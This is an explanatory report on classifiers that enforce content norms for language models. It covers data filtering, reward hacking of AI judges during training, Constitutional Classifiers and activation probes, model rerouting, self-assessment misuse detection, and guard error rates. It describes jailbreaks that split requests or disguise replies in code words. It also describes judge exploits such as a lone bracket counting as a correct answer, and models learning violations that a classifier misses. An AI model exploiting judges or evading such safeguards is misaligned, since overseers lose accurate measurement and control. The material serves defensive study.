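Filtering removes text from a model's training data. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes two simple versions for conversation data. One drops an utterance if a safety classifier flags it or the conversation before it. The other drops everything written by an author if the classifier flags more than 12% of that author's posts. If it flags 13 of an author's 100 posts, for example, the filter drops the other 87 too. This removes some bad posts that the classifier missed, but also many harmless ones.

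Filtering has had its largest successes with dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Users can easily retrain such a model to stop refusing requests, so the researchers tried to keep it from learning about biological threats at all.

The filter has two stages. A language model first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 technical documents, and a simple search flagged pretraining documents that contained two or more of them. More than 91% of the documents contained fewer and passed. A small classifier then scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The labels came from experts for the biology documents and from a language model for the general ones.

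The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no measurable loss of general ability. They also resisted training on the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The strictest filter used the word list without the classifier and removed over 8% of the documents. Wrongful removals did little harm here, since a model can learn general biology from the many documents that remain.

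The protection disappeared when the prompt contained the information. The filtered models could read a passage about a dangerous topic and answer questions about it, so a model with a search engine may not be safe even if its training data was clean.

Filtering for general harmfulness has worked less well. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it, together with a language model, to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The researchers then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. To test how well the effects lasted, they trained each model further on school mathematics and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded.

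| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of mildly unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| With educational text about why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model more vulnerable. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never encountered harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. They got their best results when they used the classifier to choose which texts to rewrite, not which to delete.

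They also inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harmful content. While the model is writing, a search procedure considers several continuations, checks how likely the tag is to follow each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. The full method reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%. The model thus learns from the tagged data to act as its own norm classifier, and it also learns the mistakes of the classifier that placed the tags.

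O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why their results differ from those of Maini and colleagues. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text, and filtering removes the examples that would have shown it what to avoid. Most content norms cover behavior of this second kind. The video game forum's rule against requests for cheating software is one example, because any model that can read and write can already write a request.

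Filtering can also lower the quality of a dataset, and cultural biases affect what gets removed (Welbl and colleagues, 2021, cited by O'Brien and colleagues).

A newer alternative keeps the flagged documents and adds comments to them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier of Maini and colleagues on about 500 million documents. They treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful, and these contained 5.5% of the tokens. A language model with a constitution then wrote a short first-person reflection for each harmful document and for a harmless sample of equal size. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and described what a well-behaved assistant would think of the text so far.

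The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on this data and compared them with models trained on the original documents and on a filtered version. All the models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than both alternatives. Those that saw reflections from the start of pretraining also followed the constitution better and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding reflections only at the end improved resistance to jailbreaks but didn't bring these other benefits. The classifier's errors probably do less damage here than in a filter, since a wrongly flagged document stays in the data and only gains an unnecessary comment.

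### From a fixed error to a growing one

When a developer uses a classifier as a filter, its misses can do only limited harm. Suppose 20% of a model's replies violate a norm, and the classifier misses 10% of these and passes 95% of the acceptable replies. Of 1,000 replies, 20 violations and 760 acceptable replies get through, so violations make up about 2.6% of what remains.

Training that uses the classifier's verdict as the reward begins the same way. The 180 violations that the classifier catches get no reward, so the model soon stops writing them. The 20 it misses get the same reward as a good reply, so the model can learn to write more of them.

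Training will make the violations that the classifier misses more common if they earn even slightly more reward than acceptable replies. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for helpfulness, and missed violations earn slightly more of it because they give users exactly what they asked for. Suppose also that this raises the odds of a missed violation against an acceptable reply by 5% in each round of training, starting from 20 to 760. Violations then make up 23% of the replies after 50 rounds, more than before training began, and 78% after 100 rounds. The classifier flags almost nothing throughout, so the developer's own measurements show steady success.

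Overoptimisation occurs when training on an imperfect score first improves the real quality of the outputs and then makes it worse, a pattern Gao and colleagues described in 2022. Bai and colleagues saw it in their Constitutional AI experiments, where overtrained models became too harsh or ended replies to all kinds of sensitive questions with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model had presumably learned to associate kind words with harmless replies, so the assistant added them whether or not they fitted.

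This can also happen when a model's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score from a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge's scores depended heavily on certain keywords, and the program ended up instructing the agent to begin each explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations.

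### What models learn from AI judges

The best recent measurements of overoptimisation come from mathematics, because researchers can check the answers and see when the judge is wrong. Content norms have no answer key, so the same failure would be harder to notice. The size of the effect may also differ, because a judge makes different mistakes about harassment than about arithmetic.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that received their solutions but not the correct answers. The table shows results after 150 steps for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same Qwen2.5 family.

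| Size of the judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The smallest judge eventually accepted everything, while the model got worse at mathematics. The largest judge was harder to fool, but its rewards didn't measurably improve the model either. Even rewards based on the correct answers brought no clear gain with this small model. They raised a larger model's accuracy by about five percentage points, but the judges' rewards still gave no detectable improvement.

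The mistakes the judges missed were often subtle. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A norm classifier could similarly miss one dangerous instruction in an otherwise polite and careful reply.

Other exploits are much cruder. Some judges accept a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, wanted to predict which of these tricks a model would discover first. They reasoned that training can only reinforce a trick if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore multiplied the two rates:

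exposure = share of replies that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model uses one trick in 2% of its replies and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. A training step with 256 replies then rewards the trick about three times. If the model uses a second trick in 0.5% of its replies and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the same step rewards it only about once. Training should therefore favor the first trick, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

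In 12 of the 36 main experiments, which used seven judges, models exploited a trick. The first trick the model came to exploit was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. One judge accepted no trick on more than 0.4% of the problems, and no model exploited that judge.

These experiments made exploitation easier than it would normally be. The untreated model used any of the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to use them more often. Without that preparation, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. A classifier with a serious flaw can therefore do little harm in a short training run if the model almost never writes text that triggers the flaw. This may be less reassuring for norm classifiers, because models write borderline replies to borderline requests more readily than they answer a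 question with a single bracket.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because of how the training method scores replies. As in Li and colleagues' training, each reply's value is its reward minus the average for its group, here eight replies, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted reply gets a value of about +0.5. If it accepts only one, that reply gets about +2.5 and has far more influence on the model. On a hard problem, the only accepted reply may be a trick. The same problem arises with a content norm when nearly everything the model writes in response to a request breaks the rule. If the classifier misses one violation, that reply is then treated as a rare success.

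Larger models behave similarly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. In principle, the developers could stop at the peak, but to find it they need to know which answers are correct, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the judge. Developers who use a norm classifier built without human labels have the same problem, because its scores can't show them when training has gone too far.

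### Remedies

The most common remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists it among the existing defences, along with the use of several reward models and retraining on adversarial examples. The penalty changes the reward for each reply to

r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the original reward, p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the reply under the original and the current model, and β is the strength of the penalty. A reply that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 if β is 0.1. If training runs to its end, the probability of each reply is proportional to p_old × e^(r/β), so the penalty puts a limit on how far any kind of reply can spread.

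The earlier example shows that the result depends heavily on β. Let flagged replies earn 0, acceptable replies that pass earn 1, and missed violations earn 1.1 because of the helpfulness bonus. Violations again start at 20%.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Violations after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 80% |

A strong penalty also preserves violations that the classifier catches, because it keeps the model close to its old behaviour, while a weak one lets the violations that the classifier misses dominate the output. The best value is in between, but in this example even a well-chosen penalty leaves more violations than the 2.6% from simple filtering. To find that value, the developer has to measure the real violation rate without relying on the classifier's own verdicts. Lyu and colleagues and Wang both trained without a penalty, so their results show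 what a judge's flaws can lead to in that case.

Using several classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1%. If they share most of their mistakes, the second adds little, and training will steer the model towards the violations that both miss. Bai and colleagues used a simpler variant, with one feedback model and 16 principles, and found that it made the preference model noticeably more robust. They also found that when the feedback model reasoned before answering, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. Limiting the preferences to between 40% and 60% reduced this problem. The researchers judged these remedies by reading the results and didn't report how much each one helped.

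Developers could also use a stronger judge, an option that Wang's results support, at least within one family of models. A stronger judge costs more to run, and this approach works only while developers have a judge capable enough to assess the model they are training.

Kenton and colleagues tried to help a weak judge by adding a critic. The same model writes a solution and then argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. If the solution earns r, the critic earns 1 − r. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers.

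In early experiments, the critic's objections became longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit objections to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining complicated problems. For content norms, a critic might point out the one dangerous step in a polite reply, but it could equally learn to make harmless replies sound sinister.

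The last remedy, which Bai and colleagues suggest, is to update the preference model during training with new AI feedback on the language model's latest replies. This should help where the preference model doesn't match the feedback model's labels, but it won't fix the feedback model's own errors, because the feedback model will label the violations it missed as acceptable again.

Correcting known flaws one at a time isn't enough either. In four experiments, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a fixed rule, and each time the model exploited another. Their exposure score correctly predicted the new trick in three of the four, so a developer could use it to decide which flaw to correct next. The developer would still need a list of possible flaws and a reliable way to tell when the judge is wrong.

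A small number of human labels can provide that check, but developers can easily expect too much from them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted their judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80% of the items in a sample from 15 directories. With the same instructions, agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. The developers had fitted the judge to the small sample, much as training fits a model to its judge.

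## How does a classifier control a model in use?

A classifier used as a guard checks exchanges while people are using the model, and it leaves the model unchanged. The model therefore can't learn to exploit the guard's mistakes, whereas it can when a classifier's output is used as the reward in training. Users can still exploit those mistakes, and some spend many hours looking for requests that the guard will miss.

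### Block, reroute or flag

When a classifier flags an exchange, the system around it can block the reply, have another model answer instead, or deliver the reply and mark the exchange for later review.

A classifier can block a harmful answer entirely or cut it off partway. If the classifier blocks a harmless answer, the user gets nothing or only part of an answer, and has to rephrase the question or ask it elsewhere. This is a small annoyance for a student with one chemistry question, but a bigger problem for a company whose software sends thousands of requests overnight with nobody there to rephrase them.

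Rerouting is usually less disruptive for the user, since a weaker model can often still give a usable answer. But it only protects against harms that require the stronger model's abilities. Almost any model can write an insult, so passing an abusive request to a weaker one would do little to enforce a norm against harassment.

Flagging a conversation for review doesn't interrupt the user, but a wrong flag can later do more harm than an interruption would. A stranger may read a private conversation, and under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Flagging also doesn't stop a harmful reply from reaching the user, so it suits fraud, where the harm builds up over many exchanges, better than weapons, where one useful answer may be enough to cause harm.

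A company can take different actions in different cases. Anthropic runs several classifiers at the same time, each for a particular kind of harm, and combines them with human review.

### One exchange, two stages

The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the user's message and the model's reply separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that exploited this, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one, attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. In the other, they had the model disguise its reply, for example with innocent code words, so that it made sense only alongside the request. Such attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two of them.

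The system the researchers built in response, also called Constitutional Classifiers++, has two stages, and the second checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. Suppose a student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why the label on a cleaning product warns against mixing it with another product.

As Claude writes its reply, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

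z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the activations at token t from all the model's layers, W is the weights and b is a constant. When z_t is positive, the probe's estimate of the chance of harm is above 50%. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

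A single alarming word, such as "toxic", could briefly raise the score, so the system uses a running average, which rises only if the score stays high over several tokens.

As in the first generation, each training label covers the whole exchange, though a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. To handle this, the researchers now give each position in the reply a weight proportional to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ controls how unequal the weights are. If a harmful reply has scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions and τ is 1, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight, so the probe is penalized very little for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless reply, the same weighting heavily penalizes any single confident alarm, which makes sense because one alarm can be enough to stop a reply.

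If the student's exchange stays below the probe's threshold, nothing more happens. If it goes above, the system escalates it to a larger classifier, which the researchers made by training Claude Haiku 4.5 on examples generated from a constitution. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

These scores are log-odds, so a probability of 90% corresponds to 2.2 and one of 2% to −3.9. If the probe gives a 90% chance of harm and the larger classifier gives 2%, the combined score is −0.54, a probability of 37%. With an illustrative threshold of 50%, the system answers the student. If the larger classifier had given 20%, the combined probability would be 64%, and the system would refuse.

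A first stage that raises many false alarms is acceptable if it escalates exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them, because most of the false alarms then use only a little extra computing. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system refused 0.05%. If the probe could refuse on its own at the same threshold, it would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges.

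The second stage can't correct the probe's missed violations, because it only checks what the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 80% of violations and the larger classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 76%, and improving the larger classifier can't raise that above 80%. Developers therefore have a good reason to set the probe's threshold low and accept the false alarms.

The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the researchers found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. So combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers did, and used less compute. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is another reason not to base refusals on the probe alone.

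### How well the two generations worked

To test the first generation of classifiers, Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

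People were harder to stop than the generated attacks. An early prototype withstood 183 participants for more than 3,000 hours, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood them for five days before four participants got answers to all eight. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across the questions.

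The 2026 paper compares four designs, including a new implementation of the first generation. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
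| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Most of the saving over the rebuilt first generation comes from newer models, a more efficient pipeline and the split into two stages. Adding the probe then cut the remaining extra computing to about an eighth. In the version without a probe, a small classifier a third the size of the larger one had to read everything, and it used 77% of the total computing.

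The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without acting on it. It counts every refused query, including any that did ask about weapons, so the share of harmless queries refused is probably a little lower.

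Robustness is the hardest to judge. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But if the system were only as robust as the single exchange classifier, testers would find an average of 1.75 such vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Ordinary software bugs around the classifiers also worked as jailbreaks.

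### From weapons to broader norms

All of these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they apply only to traffic that passes through the guard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes traffic that did not pass through it.

This design suits weapons unusually well because very few users ask about them and most conversations are far from the boundary of what the norm prohibits. The probe can therefore dismiss about 95% of traffic. A much larger share of conversations would come close to the boundary of a norm against harassment or misleading health advice. If the probe escalated 40% of exchanges, the second stage would need about seven times as much compute and would have to decide many cases on which reasonable people disagree.

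The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced enough detail on enough questions, because a partial answer about a nerve agent may be useless. An attacker who has to disguise the request also gets a worse answer. Neither fact helps a classifier prevent harassment, because one short sentence is enough to break that norm.

The two-stage design may transfer to broader norms better than the measured results do. A cheap first stage followed by a careful second one should save money wherever most traffic is clearly acceptable. But there is no reason to expect a refusal rate of 0.05%, and Anthropic's next major release gives some idea of what happens when the subject is broader.

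### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (here, copying the model's abilities into a competing one), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told.

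Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because the new model could do steps of biological research that are useful for developing both gene therapies and dangerous viruses. Anthropic therefore rerouted most requests in biology and chemistry, and tuned the classifiers to be cautious.

The safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier rate of 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries. If a session had 20 queries, 5% per session would correspond to roughly 0.26% per query, about five times the earlier rate. The safeguards also covered more subjects and were tuned more strictly, so the figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

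The safeguards held up well against attack at first. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The complaints were mostly about harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer. The classifier can be fixed quickly because it is separate from the model, but such fixes also make outside measurements go out of date. For this reason, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the system with harmless exam questions, presents its rates as a snapshot.

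Anthropic had knowingly accepted some of these wrongly flagged requests. It explained its "safety margin" in more detail after a US government directive suspended access to Fable in June and the company later restored it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. To let fewer dangerous requests through, Anthropic in effect lowered the classifiers' threshold, so they also block a large fraction of the third group and occasionally some of the fourth.

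The high-risk group shows a limit of any classifier that works from text. Breaking into a computer system is a crime or a paid service, depending on whether the owner has agreed, and the request may look the same in both cases. Anthropic therefore checks the person, through programmes that give approved security professionals and biologists more access. Cheating in video games falls outside these classifiers, so the game forum from the earlier examples would still need its own guard.

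Rerouting has become more complicated since launch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current versions up to Fable 5.2, biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them with text that somebody else wrote.

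After a mistaken switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. Anthropic also charges users for some requests that the classifiers stop before any reply appears, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It does so in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. Because of these interruptions, Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for research or drug development.

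At launch, Anthropic had also planned for Fable to keep answering requests about building frontier language models, but less effectively and without the user knowing. The system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Possible methods included changing the prompt and altering the model's activations.

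A low rate did not satisfy critics. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a developer of a small travel app points out that ordinary companies now train models too. If Claude gave bad advice on such a project, the developer couldn't tell whether the model was confused or secretly restricted. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within two days and switched to visible rerouting.

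The objection matters for accuracy as well as trust. People noticed the mistake about protein because they could see the switch, and Anthropic could then correct it. If a developer hides a classifier's actions, its mistakes look like ordinary bad answers, so users can't report them and the developer loses one of the easiest ways to find them.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Some misuse becomes clear only over a whole conversation, or over hundreds of them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for flagging such misuse, in use since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused,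 and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see any of this.

Asking the same model avoids most of the computation that a separate classifier needs to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Claude's computations for the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few words of output. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, reports that the extra computing is less than 2%.

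On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model flagged when instructed to look for harm, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so anything that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed.

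The training labels also came from a model. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview applied Anthropic's full rules to conversations and wrote sample assessments. The researchers trained Claude only on the assessment at the end of each example, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful requests that came before. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct formatting, the right verdict, category and subcategory, a correct record of any refusal, and a priority close to the teacher model's.

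Two reported results are encouraging for control over many kinds of content. Across four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many of them. It seems to draw on a general concept of harm, which a probe trained on a single subject has to a lesser extent. It may still miss the kinds of violations its teacher misses.

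Self-assessment did much worse as a live block. It reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which message to change before they try again. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment in the background. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for refusals, since it is 20 times the rate at which Constitutional Classifiers++ refused real queries. It is more tolerable when a single flag has no immediate effect and reviewers look for repeated ones.

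凤凰网 reports that this turned up one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This also helped uncover a group that was using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. In both cases, the pattern across many exchanges mattered more than any single reply.

Finding such patterns requires keeping conversations for a while. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for Fable and similar models, which is a problem for businesses that had agreements to store nothing. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. The system has been in public testing since November.

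The main objection is that the model is checking itself. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that has led the model to write a harmful reply may also distort its assessment of that reply. A small separate classifier is worse at understanding context, but the prompt hasn't already manipulated it. The weak results against persistent attackers are consistent with this worry, though they don't show how often this distortion was the cause. The problem would be worse with a model that had learned to deceive, since it could hide its misconduct in both the reply and the assessment. O’Shei expects companies to use self-assessment for subtle misuse that develops over several turns, and to keep fixed controls outside the model for the rest.

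## How often are the classifiers wrong, and what does that mean at scale?

Developers measure a guard's error rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labeled texts. One of the best open-weight guards misses about one violation in ten and wrongly flags about one acceptable text in twenty. Violations usually make up a much smaller share of live traffic than of a benchmark, and if they are rare enough, nearly every flag from such a guard will be wrong.

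### Scores on benchmarks

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports results on seven public benchmarks. OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and Aegis 2.0 cover general categories of harm. ToxicChat consists of chatbot conversations, some of them abusive, and WildGuardTest includes requests that disguise what the user wants. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests.

Across the seven, the smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9. The paper gives inconsistent error rates for the version with 4 billion parameters. One table has a false positive rate of 4.7% and a false negative rate of 7.7%, and another has 3.5% and 9.6%.

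The table below compares both versions with other open guards but omits two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's scores and excludes HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1, seven benchmarks | Average F1, five benchmarks | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 87.5 | 83.5 |
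| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 82.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 80.8 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 80.4 | 70.8 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.2 | 51.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 69.7 | 54.3 |

A guard can't make a false positive on a benchmark that contains only violations, so one that flags everything gets a perfect F1. Most of these guards score above 97 on two such benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which raises their averages. HaloGuard still has the highest average when those two are excluded.

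Part of its lead may come from familiarity. Its developers took style references from the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuard, though they kept the test portions out. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, show how much familiarity can matter. They trained three copies of the same guard, each on a different dataset, and tested every copy on all three. These are the F1 scores:

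| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

The copy trained on matching data scored higher each time, by 6 to 13 points. Each dataset has its own style and standard for what counts as harmful, and a guard learns both. The effect is probably smaller for HaloGuard, because its labels come from its own constitution. But HaloGuard's error rates also depend heavily on the test. In the paper's breakdown by language, the small version wrongly flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about five times its rate on the seven benchmarks, and misses only 0.3% of the harmful ones.

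HaloGuard checks only prompts, and replies seem to be harder to classify. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 open guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on four models' replies to them. The average F1 was 75.8 for prompts and 70.5 for replies. The best guard on prompts, an 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, had a false positive rate of 9.1% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. For YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on replies, the rates were 14.8% and 10.6%. Three language models assigned most of the labels by majority vote, so these figures largely measure agreement with those models.

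Guards with similar F1 scores can also differ a lot in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper, compares a guard called Polyglot-DC2 with a version of Qwen3Guard. Their F1 scores for detecting harm were within a point of each other, but Polyglot-DC2 flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

### From error rates to daily counts

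Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks a norm. That makes 10,000 violations and 99,990,000 acceptable exchanges. The next table shows how two guards would classify them. The first has the small HaloGuard's benchmark rates. The second catches just as many violations but has a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of real queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused.

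| | False positive rate of 4.3% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,050 | 9,050 |
| Violations missed | 950 | 950 |
| Acceptable exchanges flagged | 4,299,570 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 15% |

Only one in 476 of the first guard's flags is right. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each flag, checking a day's flags would take about 1,500 people eight hours each, and each of them would find about six violations. Checking the second guard's flags would take about 20 people, but 85% of those flags would still be wrong.

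This is a familiar problem in medicine, where a good test for a rare disease still gives many false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictions of violence. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of violations caught / false positive rate)

For the first guard, the fraction in brackets is 0.905 / 0.043, or about 21. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by about 21, wherever the guard runs. On a benchmark where half the texts are violations, the odds go from 1:1 to 21:1, so about 95% of flags are right. In the live traffic above, the odds go from 1:9,999 to 21:9,999, so almost all flags are wrong.

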